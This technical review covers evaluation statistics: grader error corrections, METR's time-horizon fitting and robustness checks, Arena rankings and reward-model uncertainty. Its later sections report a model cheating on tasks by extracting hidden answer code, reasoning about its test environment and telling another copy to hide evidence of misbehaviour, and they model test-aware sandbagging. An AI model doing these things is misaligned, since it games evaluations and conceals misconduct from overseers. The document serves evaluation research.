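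The model and item terms work like the model and question terms in a mixed model, and the grader term measures how strict each grader is. The grader × model term measures whether a grader scores one model unusually high or low, for instance because both come from the same developer. The grader × item term measures whether graders disagree more on particular prompts. Dubois and colleagues also add a length term with a separate slope for each grader. When there are many graders, they partially pool the human graders towards one average and the automated graders towards another.

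Dubois and colleagues simulated all the data in their examples, so the framework has not yet produced evidence about real graders. In the simulations, automated graders gave lower scores than people did, showed signs of favouring models from their own family, and preferred longer answers. Evidence of such biases in real graders comes from earlier studies, which, according to the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, found that graders tend to favour related models, longer outputs, and certain styles and keywords.

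The simulations show that the regression can help explain a low score on an ordinary measure of agreement. In one example, the graders' agreement was worse than chance. When the researchers removed each grader's average strictness from the fitted regression, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from some graders being consistently harsher than others. An evaluator can adjust for a consistent difference, but if the graders had disagreed at random, only more grades or better graders would have helped. The regression still needs human grades for each tested model, since without them it can't separate graders' favouritism from a real difference in the models' behaviour.

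### Error rates that change between models

Human labels are expensive, but measuring a grader's error rates once and using them for every model can make comparisons less accurate than the raw grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from the biology questions in the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, on which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen in the raw grades. Correcting both scores with one set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

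The cause was that the grader assessed Qwen's answers better than Gemma's. The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by 11. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points, and its interval excluded the true value.

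Fiedler recommends reporting both of the grader's error rates for every model, with intervals, and the difference between models in sensitivity + specificity − 1. A clear difference is a reason not to use the same correction for every model, but finding none doesn't make a shared correction safe. On mathematics questions, the models were almost tied and the grader's performance didn't clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind.

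In safety tests, a much smaller change could be enough. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 3.5%, but the second writes in a style that lowers the grader's specificity from 0.95 to 0.93. The grader would mark about 10% of the second model's responses as harmful, and a correction using the grader's error rates on the first model would estimate the true rate at 5.8%. Style can affect sensitivity too. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to a response, such as to its style, could raise a safety grader's false negative rate (the share of harmful responses it misses) by up to 24 percentage points.

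*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety graders on responses to adversarial attacks, using 6,642 human labels. One grader had already flagged all of these responses as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 to be harmful. On a balanced subset, four other graders did little better than guessing, and their accuracy varied with the tested model, the attack and the subject. One grader was right on only 45% of one model's responses to direct requests and 58% of another's. These figures don't measure accuracy on all responses, because the sample excluded everything the first grader had passed, including most of the obvious refusals.

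False alarms also distort comparisons between attacks, because an attack that makes more attempts gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader has a specificity of 0.95 and its errors are independent, it has a 99% chance of marking at least one of 100 harmless responses as a "success". In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms.

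### Faulty labels and shared faults

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth. Ilia and Aziz had two people mark the same answers to factual questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.88 on one set and 0.75 on a set of ambiguous questions. Judging harm is probably harder, and people may also disagree about values. If human labellers caught every harmful response but wrongly marked 2% of harmless ones as harmful, a true rate of 3.5% would appear as 5.4%, and labelling more responses would not correct it.

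Ilia and Aziz use a hierarchical Bayesian model that treats the correctness of each answer as unknown and estimates it along with each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The model allows for occasional human mistakes, but if people and machines tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement can look like evidence that they are right.

Adding more automated graders helps less if they make the same errors. If three graders each have a 5% false-alarm rate and make independent errors, a majority vote has a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. If they all make the same errors, the rate stays at 5%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, graders were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. Three of the graders had an overall accuracy of between 51% and 59%, but between 17% and 30% on responses that all the other graders had misjudged. If the graders' errors had been independent, accuracy would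 not have fallen on those responses.

A grader can also share faults with the model it grades, especially if both come from the same developer or learned from similar data. If both treat a certain kind of dangerous advice as safe, the model will give it and the grader will pass it. Evaluators who ask people to check only flagged responses will miss these cases. In the original example, a sensitivity of 50% instead of 90% would raise the corrected rate from 3.5% to 6.7%. To detect such a drop, people have to label some of the responses the grader passed, for every model under test.

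## Fitted capability curves, and errors outside the interval

Grading mistakes distort a rate that an evaluator could otherwise calculate directly from the results. Some capability measures are less direct, because the evaluator fits a curve to results on many different kinds of task and reports one point on it. The best known is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because older benchmarks can't compare models of very different ability, such as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7.

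A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### From task results to a horizon

METR's current suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. If nobody has completed a task, an expert usually estimates its length. Each model typically attempts a task six to eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

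METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = sigmoid(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. METR fits h and β by maximum likelihood, weighting each task by 1/√(number of tasks in its family). A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four tasks that are each the only one in their family.

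The interval comes from a three-level cluster bootstrap, which resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. The software refits the curve to each resample, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the measure's main authors writes, in a METR piece on its limitations, that they have no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

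This interval accounts for drawing different tasks from the same source, but not for changing the source. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

### Why the 80% horizon depends on the slope

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which it reads from the same curve:

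80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. Then β is 0.6/ln 2, or 0.87, and the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours. If the log-odds fell by only 0.4 per doubling, a model with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 65 minutes.

The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately. A model that improves on very hard tasks can get a flatter curve, and therefore a lower 80% horizon, without getting worse at anything. METR says that a more flexible curve would be better, but that the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

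### METR's check of its own assumptions

In March 2026 METR published a note on how much the results depend on the way it fits the curve. It had just fixed a mistake in its software, which had been subtracting a penalty proportional to β² from the log-likelihood. The penalty has the same effect as a prior centred on a slope of zero, which would mean that longer tasks are no harder, and it made every curve too shallow. A strong model passes most of the suite, and a shallower curve through those passes falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

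The logistic curve is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success on a short task, a failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure at the 50% point. A flatter curve reduces this penalty, so failures on easy tasks flatten the fit. To show this, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

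METR tried eleven other fits. One uses a single slope for all models. Another caps the chance of success at 99.5%, which makes failure on an easy task less improbable under the fit, and a third combines that cap with variation between tasks. Two replace the logistic curve with a Cauchy curve, which has much thicker tails, or a Weibull curve, which treats failure as survival studies treat death. Two more fit the logistic and Cauchy curves by least squares instead of maximum likelihood. The last four assume no formula for the curve: a local regression, a smooth curve that can only fall, a stepwise version of that curve, and a moving average. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

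The table gives Opus 4.6's horizons under four of the fits, before and after correcting for errors in the human task times. METR reports the corrected values and the percentage changes, which together imply the uncorrected values.

| Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50%, corrected | 80%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes |
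| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 7.9 hours | 90 minutes |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 7.1 hours | 85 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 6.8 hours | 74 minutes |

To compare the fits, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the results for the missing family. The fit with a shared slope, which is the limiting case of partially pooling the slopes, predicted best on both measures. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon 30% below the headline figure. Several other fits did about equally well, so the data don't identify one best curve.

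About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. Leaving these out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of this drop came from five long research tasks. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

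The other check concerns the human times, which METR treats as exact when calculating its intervals. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are therefore probably too long, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Capping every task at 8 hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. METR also added extra noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to the horizon without noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's estimate by 25–40% under the standard curve. But adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it, so the size of the correction is very uncertain.

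A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found an error in the opposite direction. Including the human attempts that failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Allowing for random error in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

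The doubling time is much more robust than the horizons. It changed by less than 10% in each of ErnestScribbler's variations, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same number leaves the rate of growth unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change that rate. People have timed few of the longest tasks, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

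### An independent Bayesian refit

METR's curve treats all tasks of one length as equally hard. An independent Bayesian refit of the data dropped this assumption by using item response theory, which examiners developed to separate students' ability from the difficulty of the questions. Each task has its own slope and its own difficulty, with the difficulty drawn from a distribution whose centre depends on the task's human time. The refit estimated the models' abilities and their growth over time together, so uncertainty about each model carried over into the trend. Like METR's analysis, it treated the recorded human times as exact.

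A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was estimated to be as hard for AI models as an average task 4.7 times as long. An "80% horizon" can therefore mean either the length at which a model has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it passes 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length. The second is shorter, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the refit put the first at about 21 minutes and the second at less than one minute. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes.

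A statistician who works with METR agreed that the second definition is the right one, but had built another Bayesian model whose 80% horizons were about twice METR's for recent models. The two Bayesian analyses used much the same data but fell on opposite sides of the published value. The statistician attributed this to the refit mixing tasks that people had timed with tasks whose length someone had only estimated. Errors in those estimates then look like real differences in difficulty, which shortens the 80% horizon. The statistician's model handled the two groups separately and calculated horizons from the timed tasks only. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on a quick look at the refit's code rather than a full comparison.

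The refit also compared four growth curves. One has a constant doubling time, two accelerate and one levels off. All four fitted past results almost equally well, each with a Brier score of 0.067. But the curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually do. A METR researcher expected results going back to 2019 to fit some of the curves less well, but the scores were just as close after the older models were added.

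METR defends its constant doubling time on the grounds that it fits models up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. The linear trend adds the same number of hours every year, so rejecting it doesn't help choose among the refit's four curves. METR also argues against a levelling curve, because growth shows no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously. That is a fair reason not to publish a ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out.

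### Results at the edge of the suite

To put an upper limit on a model's ability, an evaluator needs tasks that the model fails, as *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for its time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. This interval is proportionally narrower than Opus 4.6's, although Mythos Preview was nearer the limit of the suite. Its upper end is still well beyond the longest task, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve in a region with no data. When METR added the result, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

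For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended mainly on a scoring decision. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depends on how the evaluator scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
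|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first treatment, METR's standard one, gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures what the model achieves when it ignores the rules. A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty within each row, but not the uncertainty about which row to use. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

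METR has since changed what it measures. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five selected tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's latest assessment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks should restore an upper limit for stronger models, but open-ended tasks need human graders, who make errors too.

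Company data suggest that horizons on real work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through the midpoints of these two ranges crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours. The comparison with METR's figures is rough, because the success rates and human times are both estimates and the tasks differ in kind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes the gap to automatic grading, which favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones people do at work. This seems likely to explain part of the gap. In follow-up work, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

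### More data and a wrong model

An interval describes how far an estimate would vary if the statistical model were right. Suppose an AI model's true success rate is 95% on 15-minute tasks, 90% on one-hour tasks and 50% on eight-hour tasks, but the evaluator has only the two shorter kinds. A logistic curve through 95% and 90% crosses 50% at about 59 hours, more than seven times the true value of eight hours. With 300 independent attempts at each length, the 95% interval starts at about 7 hours and has no practical upper limit, so it contains the true value. With 100,000 attempts at each length, the interval narrows to about 48 to 74 hours and excludes the true value.

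Held-out tasks can help an evaluator choose between curves that disagree about tasks in the suite, but not between curves that differ only beyond the longest task. In the second case, the evaluator can average over the curves, weighting each by its plausibility, which gives a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty about which curve is right. The result can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose three growth curves each give a 90% chance of a month-long horizon by some date, and a fourth curve, which levels off, gives none. With equal weights, the average is 68%. Doubling the weight on the fourth curve lowers it to 54%, and past results can't show which weighting is better.

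Predictive checks compare the fitted curve with the results at each task length. *How to game the METR plot* does this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimated horizon was 59 minutes. The model passed about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, better than the curve implies, and never on tasks of two to four hours. There were only six of these longer tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests, which Anthropic may have avoided training on. Chance could also explain the failures. At a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the curve predicts a pass rate of about 29% on the longer tasks. If the model either always passes or always fails a given task, it would fail all six about 13% of the time.

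The same post suggests that the logistic formula itself produces the steady exponential trend. A METR researcher replied that other curves give the same trend, because the tasks' lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a steady rate. The post's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving, and that the topics of those tasks are public. A developer that trained on similar tasks, even for unrelated reasons, would raise its models' horizons without improving them as much at other work.

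### Errors in the results themselves

All these remedies take the recorded passes and failures as given, so they can't detect errors in the records. If 2% of tasks are broken and impossible to pass, even a perfect model scores 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. The human times can also be unrepresentative. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they come from a very small and biased sample of people. According to the reanalysis of human times, such a bias could easily shift the level of the horizons by a factor of two, but it would affect the trend much less.

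Weak elicitation is another source of error. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through suitable prompts, tools and computing budget. METR chooses the tools for each model on a separate set of practice tasks, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens (the units of text it reads and writes). Suppose a model passes half of its eight-hour tasks, and half of its failures come from running out of budget. Its real success rate on those tasks would then be 75%. At a slope of 0.6 per doubling, its horizon would be about 28 hours instead of 8. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this error makes the model seem less dangerous than it is, and repeating the test with the same budget narrows the interval without correcting the error.

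A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose it does harm in 10% of relevant cases in ordinary use but in only 1% when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. An evaluator would then observe a rate of 1.9%. After 10,000 runs the Wilson interval would be about 1.7% to 2.2%, far below the true rate of 10%. To calculate the true rate from the observed one, the evaluator would need to know how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes, and the test scores contain neither.

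METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model told another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because developers can catch open misbehaviour. If a later model showed much less of it, METR would be more worried in one respect, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to check this in an ordinary pre-release test, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

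## How a reward model can represent its own uncertainty

The statistical models behind safety scores have few enough parameters for software to sample their posteriors directly. A reward model has billions of parameters, so its developers have to approximate the posterior. The Bradley-Terry formula used in reward models is also used to rate whole chatbots from people's votes, a much smaller problem for which the full posterior is easy to calculate.

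### Ratings from votes

On Chatbot Arena, users vote for one of two models' responses or for a tie, and each model has a single Bradley-Terry score. Since only the gaps between scores matter, Arena fixes the score of one reference model, a version of Mixtral, at 1,114. It finds the other scores by maximum likelihood, counting each win twice and each tie as one win and one loss. This counts every vote twice, so anyone calculating a posterior needs to halve the counts.

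Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A and C never meet. With a flat prior, the posterior for each of the two observed gaps is close to a bell curve, centred on ln(60/40), or 0.41, with this standard deviation:

1 / √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.20

The probability that A is better than B is about 98%. The gap between A and C is 0.81. Its standard deviation is 0.29 because the errors in the two observed gaps combine. The choice of reference model changes the uncertainty of single scores but not of any gap. If B is the reference, its score has no uncertainty and the other two have standard deviations of 0.20. If A is the reference, C's standard deviation is 0.29.

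For several dozen models, a sampler can draw from the joint posterior of all the scores. The share of samples in which a model has the highest score estimates the probability that it is the best. This probability is more informative than a published rank, which can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing 2 of 57,477 Arena votes reversed the order of the top two models, GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-4-1106-preview.

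Huang and colleagues found those votes by estimating how much the gap between two models would change if each vote carried slightly less weight. Surprising votes have the most influence. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss affects the scores 19 times as much as the expected win. The two votes were upsets in which one of the GPT-4 versions lost to a model ranked below 40th. Huang and colleagues refitted the scores after each removal, so the reversals they report are real, although their search can miss others.

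Two votes can reverse only a tiny gap, so the result mostly shows that the two models were practically tied. A posterior would probably give each about a 50% chance of being the better one. But a small number of votes can also change the ranks that Arena publishes based on bootstrap intervals. A model's rank there is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and removing 29 votes was enough to change which models ranked first.

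An interval describes how much the scores would vary if Arena collected a new random sample of votes. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. Removing the most influential votes instead tests whether a conclusion depends on a few unusual data points. A credible interval can also miss this dependence, because it takes the recorded votes and the statistical model as given. The test matters most when some voters may be careless or dishonest.

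The problem also occurs outside language models. Removing 17 of 109,892 games from a dataset of NBA results changed the top team. Better data seem to make rankings harder to change. On MT-bench, where experts judged six models on 80 carefully designed questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

A reward model scores every possible response rather than a few dozen chatbots. For a model with 8 billion weights, even a bell-curve approximation to the full posterior would require a variance for each weight and a covariance for each pair, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ numbers. The true posterior isn't a bell curve, because very different sets of weights can produce the same rewards.

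Sampling is just as impractical. A sampler like the one in HiBayES takes thousands of steps and uses all the data in each one, whereas developers often train a reward model with a single pass through the data. A sampler for billions of weights would also need far more steps than one for a few hundred, and each saved sample would be a complete reward model.

Practical methods keep a few fitted models, treat only a small part of one model as uncertain, or train the model to output a spread as well as a reward. *RewardUQ* puts several of these methods into a common form, with a reward r and an uncertainty u for each response. The lower and upper bounds are r − βu and r + βu, where the developer chooses β. These bounds can't be assumed to be 95% intervals unless someone has checked how often they hold.

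### Ensembles of whole models

The most direct approximation is an ensemble. The developer trains several complete reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different random seed, and stores all of them. The seed determines the starting weights of the reward layer and usually the order of the data. Some developers also give each model its own bootstrap sample of the comparisons. The ensemble's reward for a new response is the average of the models' rewards, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation.

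If five reward models score a response 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.1, the ensemble's reward is the mean, 1.1, and its uncertainty is the standard deviation, 0.27. A standard deviation calculated from only five scores is typically off by about a third. With 20 models the typical error falls to about 16%, but training and running the ensemble takes 20 times as much compute as a single model.

The spread of scores across an ensemble of reward models reflects epistemic uncertainty, because it comes from different models that fit the same data. More comparisons would normally bring the scores closer together. But the models are not draws from the posterior, and they usually start from the same pretrained language model. If they all inherit a bias toward long answers from it, they will all score a long, bad answer highly, and the spread will be small.

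### The constant that comparisons leave open

Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, and in an ensemble this can produce a large spread that means nothing. Suppose three models score two responses to the same prompt:

| | Response A | Response B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second model | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Third model | −7 | −9 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10 | 0 |

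The models make identical predictions about which response people will prefer, yet the standard deviation of each response's reward across the models is 10. The usual training loss does not prevent this, because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Any method that uses the raw standard deviation would treat the reward for response A as extremely uncertain.

Subtracting each model's average reward over the whole dataset isn't enough. People compare responses to the same prompt, so a model can add a different constant for every prompt without changing any prediction. *RewardUQ* instead adds a penalty to the training loss for each pair:

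γ × (reward of the chosen response + reward of the rejected response)²

The penalty is smallest when the two rewards add up to zero. All three models in the table would then give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of −1, and the false uncertainty would disappear. The centred rewards still can't show whether one prompt's responses are better overall than another's, because the comparisons contain no information about that.

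An alternative is to calculate the gap within each model first and then take the standard deviation of the gaps across models, which is zero here. This works for judging which of two responses is better. Methods that need an uncertainty for a single response have to centre the rewards.

### Small heads and adapters

Most of a reward model's computation happens in its language model, which turns a prompt and response into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A small network called a head then turns the embedding into a reward. An ensemble can save computation by sharing one frozen language model and training only the heads. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with layers of 128 units. The language model runs once per response. The mean of the heads' outputs is the reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty.

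Twenty heads trained on the same embeddings could easily end up almost identical, so *RewardUQ* gives each head different random starting weights and penalises it for moving away from them. Where there are many comparisons, the data outweigh the penalty and the heads agree, but where there are hardly any, the heads disagree because each stays close to its starting weights. The starting weights therefore act much like draws from a prior.

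An ensemble of 20 reward heads on a shared embedding captures epistemic uncertainty about the head but not about the embedding. If the language model gives nearly the same embedding to a correct proof and one with a subtle mistake, all 20 heads will give both proofs nearly the same reward, so their agreement is not evidence that the rewards are accurate.

Low-rank adapters let the embedding vary too. An adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adds a correction to each chosen weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few trainable numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 instead of 16.8 million. *RewardUQ* trains eight adapters, each with its own linear head, and takes the mean and standard deviation of their rewards.

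Because each adapter changes the language model's internal calculations, the eight versions can differ in which features of a response they use as well as in how much weight they give them. The adapters take little space to store, but the language model has to run once for each one. All eight versions share the same frozen weights, so they can still share mistakes from pretraining.

### Dropout at prediction time

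Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal numbers to zero during training, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, the reward model gives the same response a slightly different reward each time, and the spread of those rewards can serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This method requires training and storing only one model.

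The version in *RewardUQ* has no separate reward head. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without first building a reward model. The reward of a response is then implicit in how much more probable training has made it:

reward = λ × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

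The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when those responses are compared. *RewardUQ* applies 20 random dropout patterns just before the final layer and computes the mean and standard deviation of the 20 resulting rewards.

Dropout is a doubtful substitute for a posterior. For a simple linear head, the variance it produces is:

[dropout rate / (1 − dropout rate)] × Σ (weight × feature)²

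Raising the dropout rate from 1% to 10% multiplies the standard deviation by 3.3 if the weights stay the same, even though the data haven't changed. The formula also doesn't include the number of comparisons, so if ten times as many comparisons lead to the same weights, the reported uncertainty stays the same, whereas a posterior would narrow. In a deep network, the effect is more complicated because the weights also adapt to dropout during training, but the developer's choice of rate still affects the result.

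### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation stays closest to the Bayesian calculation. In its usual form, the language model is frozen and the reward is a weighted sum of the features in its embedding z:

r = θᵀz

The prior on the weights θ is a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/λ. Training finds the peak of the posterior, which gives the reward. The approximation then replaces the posterior with a bell curve that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The curvature is a matrix called the Hessian:

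H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI, where w = p(1 − p)

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and p is the fitted probability that people would choose the first. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each comparison therefore adds its squared feature differences, multiplied by a weight w, and λI is the contribution of the prior. The uncertainty of a reward is:

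u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Suppose an embedding has only two features. People have made 100 comparisons between responses that differ by 1 on feature 1 and not at all on feature 2, and the votes split evenly. Each p is 0.5, so each w is 0.25. With λ = 1, the entry of H for feature 1 is 100 × 0.25 + 1 = 26, and the entry for feature 2 is just the prior's 1. The uncertainty is therefore:

- for a response with only feature 1, √(1/26) = 0.20
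- for a response with only feature 2, √(1/1) = 1.0

Both responses have an estimated reward of zero, so a point estimate would treat them as equally good. For the first, a hundred comparisons suggest that the feature makes little difference. For the second, nobody has compared responses that differ on the feature, so the zero comes entirely from the prior. The uncertainty is epistemic, so 400 evenly split comparisons instead of 100 would halve the first response's uncertainty to 0.10.

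Lopsided votes carry less information about the size of a reward gap, because a large gap and a very large one both produce nearly unanimous votes. If 95 of the 100 votes had favoured feature 1, the prior would pull the fitted probability down to about 92%. Each comparison would have a weight of about 0.07, and the uncertainty would be 0.35.

*RewardUQ*, like some earlier work, leaves out the weights w. A developer who keeps collecting data can then add new comparisons to H without recalculating the old terms. But w is never more than 0.25, so leaving it out makes the data seem at least four times as informative as they are. In the example, the uncertainty falls from 0.20 to 0.10 for the even split and from 0.35 to 0.10 for the lopsided one. The result is no longer a posterior standard deviation, though it may still be useful for ranking responses by uncertainty.

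The gap between two rewards can be much less uncertain than either reward. Suppose response A has both features and response B has only feature 2. Their rewards have uncertainties of 1.02 and 1.00, mostly because of feature 2, which affects both rewards equally and so cancels in the gap. Applying the formula to the difference between the embeddings gives an uncertainty of 0.20 for the gap. With β = 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A then ranges from 45% to 55%. *RewardUQ* calculates its bounds by pairing the upper bound of one reward with the lower bound of the other, which would give 12% to 88%.

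Like an ensemble of heads, this form of the Laplace approximation treats the embedding as fixed. Developers can also apply the approximation to the weights of a low-rank adapter, which accounts for some uncertainty about the embedding but requires more computation.

### Models that output a variance or quantiles

Ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data. A variance head instead estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the reward itself, such as disagreement between the people who gave feedback. The model outputs a mean and a variance for each response, and training averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible rewards. This adds almost no computation.

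Comparisons between two responses often can't distinguish a small reward gap from a larger, noisier one. A gap of 1 with no noise predicts that 73% of people will prefer the better response, and so does a gap of 2 if each reward has a standard deviation of about 2. Only comparisons with other responses can help tell these cases apart. The predicted variance is also a point estimate, and it may be badly wrong for an unfamiliar kind of response. An ensemble of models with variance heads can represent both kinds of uncertainty, with the predicted variances representing noise and the spread of the predicted means representing epistemic uncertainty.

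In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict several quantiles for each response, such as the rating that 90% of ratings would fall below. The median serves as the reward, and the distance between a low and a high quantile measures the spread. This method doesn't require the rewards to follow a bell curve. Because the model is trained on numerical ratings rather than comparisons, the rating scale fixes the additive constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

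Pan and colleagues train each quantile with the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 when the prediction is one point below the actual rating and 0.1 when it is one point above. The average loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction.

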